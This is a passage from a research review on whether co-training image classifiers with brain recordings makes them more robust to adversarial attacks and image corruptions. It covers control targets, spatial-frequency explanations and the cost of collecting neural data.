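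In an invented example, the baseline labels 30% of corrupted images correctly, the network with real recordings 30.5%, and the shuffled network 26%. The network with real recordings beats the shuffled one by 4.5 points, but 4 of those points come from the shuffled network scoring below the baseline, and only half a point is a gain over the baseline. The share of that gain that the shuffled network reproduces is (26 − 30)/(30.5 − 30), or −800%, which is meaningless because there was hardly any gain to reproduce.

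The shuffled networks may have lost accuracy in general, not just robustness. A network that classifies worse overall also scores lower on corrupted images, and a drop on all 19 very different corruptions looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a new weakness to some kind of corruption. The shuffled networks' accuracy on clean images would show whether this is right. If they also kept a regularization strength chosen for the real recordings, it may have been far too high for a meaningless target.

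Jain and colleagues reasonably interpret DCCA's reaction as sensitivity to the structure of the data, but a loss can be sensitive to that structure without making the network more robust.

The VICReg results are better evidence that pairing matters. For contrast, fog and frost, training with the real recordings beat the baseline and shuffling them significantly reduced the score, so at least part of the gain depended on the correct pairing. Shuffling also reduced scores on other corruptions, including several kinds of noise on which VICReg had no significant gain over the baseline. For those kinds of noise, the difference could again mostly reflect harm from training on shuffled recordings.

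The evidence is less convincing for contrast than for fog and frost. InfoNCE also improved performance on low-contrast images, and shuffling made no detectable difference to that improvement. Some of VICReg's gain on these images may therefore come from the same generic effect, which is not specific to the brain data.

Shuffling the brain responses makes no difference with InfoNCE, which fits the suspicion that the method uses them mainly as labels for individual images. A wrong response works as well as the right one as a label, as long as it is always paired with the same image.

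Jain and colleagues compared each loss with the baseline, not with the other losses, so counting the corruptions on which each loss gave a significant gain does not establish that VICReg is better than the other two. Ranking the losses this way has the same weakness as comparing a significant neural gain with a non-significant shuffled one. Their comparison of brain areas under DCCA has this weakness too. Matching IT alone gave significant gains on pixelation and JPEG compression, while matching V1, V4 or all three areas gave none. This suggests an advantage for IT but does not directly test IT against V1.

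They also trained on all the neural data and kept none for evaluation, so it is unclear whether the networks became more like the monkey's visual system on new images or only reduced the loss on the training images.

### How the three studies can disagree

| | Dapello and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain data | Macaque IT | Seven human areas, fMRI | Macaque V1, V4 and IT |
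| Network | CORnet-S, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-18 | CORnet-Z, trained from scratch |
| Matching | CKA | Linear readout | DCCA, InfoNCE, VICReg |
| Robustness test | PGD at 1/1020 | Several attacks, mostly larger | 19 common corruptions |

The studies measured different kinds of robustness, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. Training a network to match a target could make it less sensitive to tiny adversarial changes without helping it on blurred or pixelated images. Running adversarial attacks on the networks that Jain and colleagues trained, or testing the other two groups' networks on common corruptions, would settle this without new recordings.

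Jain and colleagues offer two other reasons why their results differ from those of the earlier IT study. First, the studies used different losses, and CKA constrains a whole layer while DCCA leaves most of it free. Second, CORnet-Z is much shallower than CORnet-S, had no ImageNet training, and labelled only about 45% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, so its features may be too limited to represent what IT neurons respond to.

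Their third reason is that the monkeys in the earlier study saw simpler images from a few categories, which might have evoked more consistent responses. This reason is doubtful because Dapello and colleagues appear to have trained on images from the same 2015 experiment that provided the later study's V4 and IT data.

How the brain data reached the network probably matters as well. Shao and colleagues had a predicted response for every image in the classification task, so their network learned the label and the brain response from the same image. Jain and colleagues used recorded responses to a few thousand separate images. Safarani and colleagues thought that learning both tasks from the same images had helped their macaque V1 network too.

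The results are also consistent with brain data helping most when the recordings and the classification task cover the same kinds of objects. Dapello and colleagues found no benefit for categories outside their recordings. Shao and colleagues found smaller gains on CIFAR-100 than on 50 categories chosen to resemble the scanned photographs, although CIFAR-100's images are also much smaller. Jain and colleagues used CIFAR-100 throughout and found little benefit.

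The category explanation predicts this pattern, but a brain-specific effect could also produce it if the recordings only teach a network about the objects they include. Training networks on half of the recorded categories, once with brain responses and once with labels as the target, and testing them on both halves would help to distinguish the two explanations. If training on brain responses improved robustness on the untrained half and training on labels did not, category information could not be the whole explanation.

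## Testing whether spatial frequency explains the gain

Control targets show whether a gain in robustness depends on brain data, but not what changed inside the network. One suggestion is that co-trained networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse shape. If that makes them robust, researchers could produce the same change without recordings, for example by blurring the images.

### Coarse shape and fine detail

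Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns that differ in width, orientation and position. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the overall layout and coarse shape of objects, while high frequencies carry sharp edges, texture and most pixel noise. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles.

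A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and its standard deviation σ sets the width of that neighbourhood. The blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern with f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 1.5 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 89% of its contrast, but one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps only 6%. An attacker would have to make the finer pattern 16 times stronger to get the same effect as without the blur, unless the network learned to amplify what remained. Blurring changes photographs less because most of their variance is at low frequencies.

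To test this explanation, researchers first measure how much co-trained networks rely on each frequency range and check whether the more robust networks share a preference. They then impose that preference on networks trained without brain data. If the preference causes the gain, these networks should become about as robust as the co-trained ones. The second step is needed because the preference could be a side effect of whatever made the co-trained networks robust.

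### Measuring the preference in mouse and macaque networks

In 2023, Li and colleagues measured frequency preferences in a ResNet-18 co-trained with mouse V1 and a VGG-19 co-trained with macaque V1. Both networks improved most on noise corruptions, which are mainly high-frequency.

They also found the smallest adversarial perturbation for each image and calculated its half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lies. Attacks concentrate on the patterns a network is most sensitive to, so a low half-power frequency suggests sensitivity to coarse patterns. Finally, they combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, and raised the cutoff between the two until the network was equally likely to classify the hybrid image as either object. If this cutoff, called the reversal frequency, is low, the network needs only the coarsest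 part of a photograph to classify its object.

| Network | Half-power frequency (cycles per pixel) | Reversal frequency (fraction of the highest frequency) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 baseline | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-18 with mouse V1 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| VGG-19 baseline | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG-19 with macaque V1 | 0.306 | 0.376 |

Training on mouse data shifted the network strongly towards low frequencies. Training on macaque data produced a shift about a third as large on hybrid images and less than a tenth as large on attacks, but the macaque network still withstood perturbations 34% larger than its baseline did. Li and colleagues suspected that macaque V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency.

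The animals' eyesight could explain the difference. Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle, and the images in the mouse experiment were about 67.5 degrees high, so the neurons preferred about 2.7 cycles per image. Macaque V1 neurons prefer about 2.43 cycles per degree, and their images covered about 6.7 degrees, which gives about 16.3 cycles per image. The mouse target therefore mostly describes which photographs look alike when seen very coarsely.

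Attias and colleagues found a similar shift without brain data. Successful attacks on networks trained with their thresholded pixel target had relatively more low-frequency power than attacks on untreated networks.

### Blurring without a brain

Li and colleagues then built the preference for low spatial frequencies directly into networks. They put a fixed blurring layer (σ = 1.5 pixels) in front of a ResNet-18 and trained it on colour CIFAR-10. In another network, the front layer kept only the 512 principal components with the most variance across the training images, which also removes mostly fine detail. They chose both settings to keep clean accuracy near 90%, similar to the specialized defences in the comparison.

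The comparison covered these two networks, six ordinary ones, seven adversarially trained ones and two trained to resist corruptions. It generally took larger perturbations to fool networks with lower half-power frequencies, and Li and colleagues reported that the simple front layers made networks about as robust as the specialized methods did. When they varied the blur's σ from 1 to 3 pixels, accuracy on corrupted images was highest at intermediate values.

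The relationship was weaker on ImageNet's larger photographs. Two adversarially trained networks had lower reversal frequencies than the ordinary network but were less accurate on corrupted images. Li and colleagues concluded that low frequencies alone explained robustness less well for larger images.

Li and colleagues did not compare the mouse network with the blurred networks, because the mouse network classified grayscale images and the blurred networks classified colour ones. That comparison would have been the most useful one for judging the mouse data. Without it, we don't know how much of the mouse network's robustness gain blurring can reproduce. Researchers could find out by training a ResNet-18 on grayscale CIFAR-10 with enough blur to match the mouse network's reversal frequency, then running the same attacks on both networks.

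Another way to impose low frequencies is to smooth the network's own filters. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) did this to a network with fixed random filters and made it much more robust to adversarial attacks without reducing clean accuracy. Before smoothing, this network had rougher filters than an ordinarily trained network but was more robust. Comparing those two networks would have suggested that smoother filters reduce robustness, the opposite of what the smoothing experiment showed.

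### A correlation of 0.98

The range of spatial frequencies that people use to recognize objects might also matter. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to photographs one octave at a time and tested how well 14 people and 76 networks could classify the objects. People were sensitive to noise only in a band about one octave wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Later work calls this band the human channel. The networks' bands were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide.

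Brain data may make networks robust by leading them to use the same spatial-frequency band as humans. The 2023 results cast doubt on this, because stronger adversarial training made networks more robust but widened their bands, making them less like the human band. Blurring experiments can't settle the matter. A blur with σ = 1.5 pixels leaves half the contrast at 28 cycles in a 224-pixel image, so any benefit could come from the low frequencies or from what remains of the human band.

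Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested both ranges in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They first used PGD at 4/255 to attack the seven networks guided by human brain scans and the four controls from the 2024 study. They kept the perturbations that succeeded and measured the share of each perturbation's power in each of six frequency bands. They then correlated the change in each share, relative to the baseline network, with the gain in robustness, using rank correlation, which compares only the order of the networks.

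| Band (cycles per image) | Pixels per cycle | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | More than 64 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | 16–32 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 4–8 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | 2–4 | −0.81 |

The baseline is the reference, so each correlation covers the other ten networks. With no ties, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two pairs of adjacent networks. The frequency profiles were also very similar with other perturbation sizes, with L2 attacks and with FGSM.

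These correlations are not independent, because the shares of all the bands add up to 100%. Suppose a network's attacks have 1 unit of power at low frequencies, 3 in the middle and 6 at high frequencies. If training halves only the high-frequency power, the middle share rises from 30% to 43% even though the power there has not changed. More robust networks could appear to rely more on the human channel only because they are less sensitive to fine detail.

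Frequency explanations have less support when a wider range of networks is compared. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared or differed between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Neither frequency preferences nor the width of the frequency band reliably predicted performance across the paper's tests.

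### Imposing each preference

To impose a frequency preference, Shao and colleagues scrambled the other frequencies in some of the training images. Each wave in an image has an amplitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets its position. Changing the phases at random keeps the contrast at every frequency but destroys the edges and shapes that the waves form together. The new phase of each wave is the angle of

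M·e^(iφ) + (1 − M)·e^(iφᵣ),

where φ is the original phase and φᵣ is a random one. The mask M is 1 for frequencies the network should use and 0 for those it should ignore, with a gradual transition between them.

They scrambled the unwanted frequencies because ordinary filtering removes them from only some images, and a network can still use them in the rest. Scrambling makes these frequencies misleading, so training discourages the network from using them.

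They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, with five seeds per condition, and scrambled either 30% or 50% of the training images. One condition preserved the human channel and another preserved only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Two more used masks shaped like Gaussian blurs, one with σ = 1.5 pixels and the other with a mixture of widths. They tested the networks on normal photographs attacked with PGD, at perturbation sizes from 1/255 to 7/255.

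The human channel had the highest correlation with robustness, but training networks to rely on it made them less robust than the baseline. Scrambling more images reduced robustness further. The frequency profiles confirmed that the training had increased reliance on the channel, so an ineffective manipulation does not explain the failure. Networks trained to prefer low frequencies were about as robust as the baseline or slightly more so.

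Imposing both preferences together also reduced robustness, even though these networks had the frequency profiles closest to those of the brain-guided networks. Finally, Shao and colleagues scrambled one frequency band of the image at a time. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. The human channel is therefore not the only band that robustness depends on.

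This is strong evidence that relying on the human channel does not cause the gain. A correlation of 0.98 had made it look like the best explanation, and it failed only when an experiment changed the preference directly. Part of the harm may have come from a general loss of accuracy, since up to half the training images were badly degraded and the robustness score counts raw accuracy under attack. Even then, the human channel would not explain the gain.

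### How much low frequencies can explain

The evidence against low frequencies as the explanation is less decisive. The brain-guided networks had started from pretrained weights, so Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks the same way to compare them directly. Training with only the lowest frequencies intact shifted reliance toward low frequencies about twice as much as brain guidance did, but the network did not outperform any of the seven guided networks. Training with the mixture of blur-shaped masks shifted reliance up to four times as much and made the network about as robust as the one guided by LO.

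Shao and colleagues call these gains modest because such large shifts should have produced more robustness if low frequencies were the main cause. That argument assumes that larger shifts produce more robustness. Li and colleagues found that too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images, so the shift in the low-frequency networks may have been too large. A fairer test would be to impose a shift of the same size as in the guided networks.

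Matching the LO-guided network is also substantial, because LO had given larger gains than V1, V2 or V4. A low-frequency preference without brain data may therefore be enough to produce gains as large as those from these earlier areas, though not those from TO. But it doesn't explain how the guided networks became robust with much smaller shifts in frequency preference.

How the preference is imposed also matters. When Shao and colleagues filtered the images instead of scrambling them, no condition improved robustness. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, also reported no gains with filtering and a noise-based method.

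Shao and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training images may imitate the brain poorly. It pushes the whole network towards one range of frequencies, whereas neurons within a single brain area prefer many different ones. Some of those preferences may also come from the wiring of the visual system, which a network can't acquire from altered images. A fixed blurring layer builds a preference for low frequencies into the network, but it also changes the gradients used in training and in white-box attacks, so it is hard to attribute its benefits to frequency alone.

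Visual experience also involves more than blur. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. The networks became more resistant to attacks and corruptions without brain recordings. When an object's shape and texture suggested different answers, blur alone raised the share of judgements based on shape only from 0.34 to 0.41, while reduced contrast alone raised it to 0.73. These separate tests measured reliance on shape, not adversarial robustness, but they suggest that blur may be a weak substitute for the full developmental sequence.

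### Is geometry a better explanation?

Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness depends more on geometry, meaning the compact, well-separated categories that the guided networks learned. A network that groups images this way should come to rely on features that change little between views of an object. Coarse shape changes less than fine texture, so the network could develop a preference for low frequencies as a by-product.

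To test part of this idea, they compared the networks' representations of 1,000 photographs with human brain responses in V1, V4 and TO. Most of the frequency-trained networks were no more similar to the brain than the baseline. The strongest mixture of low-frequency masks slightly increased similarity to V1 and V4, but much less than brain guidance did.

This shows that frequency training doesn't reproduce the brain's geometry, but it doesn't show that the missing geometry makes the guided networks robust. Shao and colleagues trained those networks to match the same brain areas, so their greater similarity to those areas is expected. The manifold guidance experiment is better evidence because it imposed the geometry directly. However, its target came from brain data, so geometry needs the same test as spatial frequency, for example with targets built from category labels instead of brain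 data.

### Do the V1 and higher-area results conflict?

The two studies can both be right because they tested different brain data on very different images. The mouse network classified CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles across their width, so they contain none of the spatial frequencies in the human channel.

The same blur also has a different effect at the two image sizes. With σ = 1.5 pixels, it halves contrast at 4 cycles per image in a 32-pixel picture and at 28 cycles per image in a 224-pixel one. Shao and colleagues used a mask based on this blur, so they preserved much finer detail, relative to the whole picture, than Li and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The weak result with that mask therefore doesn't contradict the success of blurring on small images.

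Low frequencies probably explain much of the gain from mouse V1 but less of the gain from higher human areas. The mouse neurons preferred coarse patterns, the network trained to match them shifted strongly towards those patterns, and training on a target computed from pixels produced a similar shift. In the human study, the shifts were small compared with the gains. Training on macaque V1 also gave a noticeable gain with only a small shift, so the difference may depend on the species and the images as much as on the brain area.

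To test whether spatial frequency explains the gain, researchers could co-train one network with mouse V1 and another with TO, while adjusting the training images so that both networks kept the baseline's frequency profile. If the mouse gain disappeared and the TO gain remained, the two kinds of brain data would improve robustness in different ways.

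## Deciding whether more recordings are worth collecting

Dapello and colleagues called for larger neural datasets to increase the gains they had found with macaque IT. Jain and colleagues, whose gains were small, suggested enlarging their dataset with predicted responses. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, recommends large-scale recordings from sensory areas during rich, changing stimuli. Safarani and colleagues, by contrast, expected denoising models like theirs to reduce the need for animal experiments.

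New recordings are worth collecting for robustness only if they would add robustness that a training target that requires no recordings could not. The gains from existing recordings don't show whether they would.

### What researchers can already use

Many studies of robustness used fewer recordings than are now public. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, worked with eight public datasets, including these four:

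| Dataset | Source | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 V4 and IT recordings | Macaques, electrodes | 3,200, typically shown about 50 times each |
| THINGS Ventral-stream Spiking Dataset | Two macaques, 1,024 electrodes in V1, V4 and IT | 22,248 shown once, plus 100 shown 30 times |
| THINGS-fMRI | Human brain scans | 8,640 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | Human brain scans | 70,000 |

The THINGS spiking data cover about seven times as many images as the IT data that Jain and colleagues used. Researchers could use them to test the value of a larger dataset before paying for a new one.

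For mice, predictive models have become large enough to replace some recording. Mineault and colleagues describe one trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight animals. With that training, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions as good as 76 minutes would have given without it. *OmniMouse* (2026) scales this kind of model to 150 billion neural tokens, the pieces of recorded activity it trains on. The paper notes that there is no consensus on whether the scaling laws of machine learning apply to single neurons.

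Mineault and colleagues also extrapolated from ten studies to estimate how much recording a good predictive model needs. They projected that explaining 80% of the explainable variance in a neuron's responses would take about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 for mouse V1 and 26 for macaque V4. The studies used different images and methods, so these figures are rough.

The projections are for individual neurons, and the features that all the neurons share improve much more slowly with more data. These models have a core, which extracts those features from the image, and a readout for each neuron, which weights them. In one mouse dataset, performance followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of the amount of data, with a slope of 1.13 for the readouts and 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as much data would raise the share of variance a core can explain from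 70% to only about 77%. Co-training depends heavily on the core, because every predicted response is a weighted sum of its features.

### Does robustness grow with the amount of data?

Safarani and colleagues found a link between V1 prediction and robustness across 60 networks that differed in their ratio of neural batches to classification batches, with 12 ratios and five seeds for each. The neural recordings came from the same 458 neurons for every network. The result can therefore help decide how much of a network's training to spend on neural data, but not how much data a laboratory should collect.

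They ran the same analysis with shuffled responses but not with a synthetic target. Their networks also did better with a model's predicted responses to 100,000 images than with recorded responses to 24,000, but the predictions needed no extra recording.

Attias and colleagues varied the number of images used with their thresholded pixel target. They normally used 5,000 images, but 1,000 or even 100 still improved robustness to the black-box attacks they tried. More images may add little because training used only about half a million image pairs. A set of 100 images contains 4,950 pairs, a set of 1,000 contains 499,500, and a set of 5,000 contains about 12.5 million. Training therefore used each pair about once with 1,000 images and never used most of the pairs with 5,000.

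The result with 100 images also makes it unclear what the network learns from the target. If pixel similarities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier estimate, only about 38 of the 4,950 pairs would have a target of 1 or −1, and the rest would have a target of 0. Either a few dozen pairs of lookalikes and opposites are enough, or most of the benefit comes from the pairs with a target of 0. Attias and colleagues did not run the mouse target at these sizes, so nobody can yet compare the two curves.

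In the largest scaling study of joint training on a task and brain data, Gokce and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on both image classification and neural responses. They measured how well the networks predicted brain responses. With more neural data, predictions improved on five of the six datasets, with no clear sign of levelling off. The total improvement was small. For a small vision transformer, the average noise-corrected correlation with brain responses rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

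Convolutional networks, the kind used in nearly all the robustness studies, benefited little and sometimes got worse. Gokce and colleagues also confirmed, with a control that broke the pairing between images and responses, that the improvement depended on correct pairing. They did not replace the brain data with a synthetic target, and their main results don't include robustness to attacks.

More data of the same kind may also be partly redundant. In *iBrain* (2026), the variance explained on one test of decoding movement rose from 88.2% to 91.4% as the pretraining data grew from 500 to 7,160 hours of brain recordings, with smaller gains beyond 2,000 hours. The paper suggests recording more varied subjects and tasks rather than recording for longer. For robustness, the choice of brain area may matter more than the variety or length of recordings, since Shao and colleagues found larger gains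 with later areas for the same number of images.

Simulations suggest that noise could also limit the benefit. Mineault and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a stand-in for the brain because it can supply unlimited responses. They trained a second network on simple one-dimensional digits, with and without matching the similarities between the first network's responses to clean examples. With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was 45% without matching and 62% with it. Adversarial training gave 68%, and adding matching to it raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

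In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the first network's activity reduced the benefit and eventually removed it. A large set of noisy recordings could therefore help less than a small set of clean ones.

### A scaling experiment with controls

If robustness rises with the number of recorded images, the recordings may not be the reason. More images give any target more pairs to teach from and make memorization harder. More neurons and more repeats reduce noise, which would also improve a target made from a noisy artificial network. The quantity to measure is therefore the gap:

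gap = robustness with the neural target − robustness with the best brain-free target.

Researchers could measure the gap at different numbers of images, neurons and repeats by discarding parts of existing datasets. The 2015 V4 and IT recordings allow every combination of the three, because each image has many repeats. The THINGS spiking data can raise the maximum number of images from 3,200 to 22,248.

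When recording time is fixed, showing more images means repeating each one fewer times. Suppose a session allows 6,000 presentations, and noise contributes as much as the signal to a single response. Showing 6,000 images once would shrink a true similarity of 0.8 to about 0.40. Showing 1,500 images four times would give 0.64, and showing 600 images ten times would give 0.73. Recording more neurons reduces the random scatter around the shrunken value but doesn't correct the shrinkage, because each new neuron adds noise along with its signal.

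Besides equal training for every network, the comparison needs some rules of its own:

- Each smaller dataset should be a subset of the larger ones, so that a lucky choice of images doesn't distort the curve.
- Researchers should refit the denoising model and retune the regularization strength at every size, since a noisier target may need a different strength.
- The classifier should match predicted responses to the same full set of images every time. Only the amount of recording behind the predictions then changes.

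The brain-free targets should include the thresholded pixel rule, category labels and the similarities of an adversarially trained network. Another control would imitate the recording process. Researchers would pick as many units from the adversarially trained network as there are recorded neurons, add noise until the units are as unreliable as the neurons, and denoise their responses the same way. If robustness rose as steeply with more simulated recordings as with more real ones, better denoising alone could explain the rise.

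Researchers should choose the best brain-free target on one set of training runs and measure the gap on new runs, so that a lucky score doesn't favour the controls.

Computing time is unlikely to prevent this experiment. Attias and colleagues needed about 34 minutes on one graphics processor to train a ResNet-18 with their target. Testing three different numbers of images, neurons and repeats, with ten seeds for every combination, would take 270 runs, or about 153 hours at that speed. Training networks on larger photographs would take much longer.

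### When the results would favour recording

The invented results below give accuracy under a fixed attack, in percent. The neural curve is the same in both cases.

| Recorded images | Neural target | Best brain-free target, case A | Best brain-free target, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 39 | 42 |
| 16,000 | 46 | 40 | 48 |

In case A, the gap grows from −2 to 1 to 6 points. The brain-free target is levelling off at about 40% while the neural target gains 6 points each time the dataset quadruples, so there is a good argument for recording more. In case B, the neural target improves just as quickly but stays 2 points behind the brain-free target. Someone who saw only the neural curve would make the same decision in both cases.

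The gap needs a confidence interval too. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, ten runs per target give a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points around the gap. That interval would exclude zero for the 6-point gap in case A but not for the 1-point gap.

A brain-free target can also be computed for images that no animal has seen. Suppose its accuracy were 36%, 38% and 40% at the three sizes, a gain of 2 points per quadrupling. The neural target, at 46%, would still lead by 6 points at 16,000 images. But if the trend continued, the brain-free target would also reach 46% with about a million photographs, which cost almost nothing to process. Recording would then be a poor way to spend money on robustness, despite the neural target's lead at equal sizes. So although a comparison on equal numbers of images can support a brain-specific effect, a spending decision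 should let each target use as many images as the budget allows.

### Putting a price on brain data

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, worked out the economics for a simplified case. In their model, the task and the brain responses both depend linearly on the input, with Gaussian noise. They defined an exchange rate ρ between brain samples and labelled examples:

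error(n_B brain samples, n_T labels) = error(no brain samples, n_T + ρn_B labels).

If ρ is 0.5, for example, 1,000 brain samples reduce the error as much as 500 extra labels. The rate falls as brain samples accumulate. When the recorded features lack some of the information needed for the task, the total value of brain data also has an upper limit. Even recordings of features unrelated to the task can help slightly, which is a theoretical example of generic regularization.

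With a large budget, recording is worthwhile in this model only if F is greater than 1, where

F = (c_T/c_B) × (1 − d_ℓ/d_x) × (σ_y²/δ).

Here c_T is the cost of a label and c_B the cost of a brain sample. The ratio d_ℓ/d_x compares the number of dimensions in the recorded brain features with the number in the input. The last term compares the noise in the task labels, σ_y², with δ, the difficulty of extracting the task's features from the recordings. (The rule applies when δ is positive.)

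If a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label and the brain features have a tenth as many dimensions as the input, σ_y² must be more than 22 times δ for brain data to be worth collecting. In a simulation of fMRI with settings chosen to favour brain data, Lewis and colleagues found that the best plan at this cost ratio was to collect none. Narrowly passing the threshold achieves little, since at F = 2 the saving is only about 9% of what unlimited free brain data would be worth. They conclude that brain data is worth collecting "only as a small auxiliary dataset" and under narrow conditions on cost.

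The model differs greatly from an image classifier under attack. It measures average squared error, and it can show large gains when test inputs vary in directions the brain ignores. For adversarial inputs, however, the exchange rate between recordings and labels can become negative, meaning that brain data does harm. The model also compares recordings only with more labels, and recordings would be worth even less if a synthetic target supplied some of the same benefit.

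### Are neurons robust enough to copy?

Researchers collect more data in the hope that a sufficiently accurate copy of the visual system would inherit its robustness. In 2022, Guo and colleagues challenged this by testing how easily small image changes could disrupt the neurons themselves. They implanted two electrode arrays in a monkey's IT and, for each of 21 recording sites, searched for small image changes that would raise or lower the site's firing as much as possible.

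The researchers couldn't compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they used a model of it, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an added readout to represent the 21 sites. They used PGD to design perturbations for the model, showed the monkey the original and altered images, and retrained the model on the recorded responses. They repeated this cycle over six days. Between the second and the last day, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

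Their measure for site i was its average largest response change, divided by the normal spread σᵢ of its responses to different photographs:

sensitivity = average over images x of max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| / σᵢ, with the L2 size of δ at most ε.

Noise alone makes two responses differ, which would exaggerate this measure. Guo and colleagues therefore added a change if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and subtracted it otherwise.

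Units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times more sensitive than the IT sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The real difference between the IT sites and the adversarially trained networks could be larger, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model, while those on the networks used exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts.

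The perturbations were small. In a separate test, people shown an original image and a version altered by a perturbation of L2 size 1 could tell they differed only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a size of 10, altered images from a site's least preferred categories made it fire at 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for images from its most preferred categories.

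If neurons are no more robust than the units of an adversarially trained network, training a network to match their responses may never make it more robust than adversarial training does, however many neurons researchers record.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accepted the measurements but not the implication for vision as a whole. They argued that robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. They assumed that the monkey still recognized the objects. If so, its perception did not depend on a few neurons that each signal a category, and the information must be spread across a population. Guo and colleagues had already suggested that some unknown mechanism, in IT or a later area, might correct the errors. They had also suggested that primate vision may be less robust than it seems. The experiment did not test whether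 the monkey misidentified anything.

A population of neurons could be more robust than its members if different image changes are most harmful to different neurons. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 equally sensitive neurons that agree about the category, and that small image changes affect each one linearly. If the same change is most harmful to every neuron, the average is as fragile as a single neuron. If the most harmful changes are unrelated, the best attack on the average moves it only 1/√100, or a tenth, as far as an attack of the same size could move a single neuron. If those changes have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the best attack moves the average √[(1 + 99 × 0.1)/100], or about a third, as far.

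Artificial networks also base their decisions on many units, so they could benefit in the same way. To find out whether the brain has an advantage, researchers would need to attack decisions read out from many IT neurons and from an equal number of network units. The single-site results don't predict the outcome, because they don't show whether one perturbation can disrupt many neurons at once.

The ceiling is also well above the robustness of current co-trained networks, which are still far less robust than adversarially trained ones. Recordings could therefore still make a network without an explicit defence more robust, but an adversarially trained network might provide an equally robust training target without recording from an animal.

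Networks could learn different things from the two targets even though the targets have similar sensitivity. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with macaque V4 and IT. The networks' representations had moved away from those of ordinary networks but were no closer to the monkeys'. IT could still contain useful information that robust networks lack.

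Recording responses to a different kind of image might be more useful than recording more of the same. Co-training studies mostly use responses to ordinary photographs, which don't directly show how neurons react to the tiny changes an attacker makes. Mineault and colleagues identify this as a bottleneck and recommend measuring responses to adversarial images while adapting the images to the neurons, much as Guo and colleagues did. Networks could then be trained to match how much a neural population's response changes when an image changes slightly. Training on these recordings would have to outperform a simple alternative that uses no brain data, which is to train the network's response not to change at all.

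### Value for neuroscience

A small or negative gap would weaken the case for collecting more recordings to make classifiers robust, but the recordings would still be useful for understanding the brain. Neuroscientists want models that predict neural responses accurately, and synthetic targets can't replace recordings for that purpose. Gokce and colleagues found that the amount of neural data used to fit the mapping from network features to brain responses had the largest effect on prediction accuracy, which rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. Lonnqvist and colleagues called for larger recordings to improve how researchers judge models of vision.

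Mineault and colleagues similarly separate the two purposes. They consider the direct path from neural data to robust networks "rather narrow", but they hope that understanding how the brain forms robust representations will inspire better algorithms. That benefit wouldn't appear in a scaling curve for co-training. It depends on experiments that explain a mechanism, and those experiments may need different recordings from the ones that make the best training target.

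Testing an existing neural dataset as a training target takes only computing time. Collecting new recordings specifically to improve robustness needs a stronger justification. A proposal could provide one by first showing, on public data, that the robustness gap between networks trained on neural recordings and control networks grows as more recordings are used.
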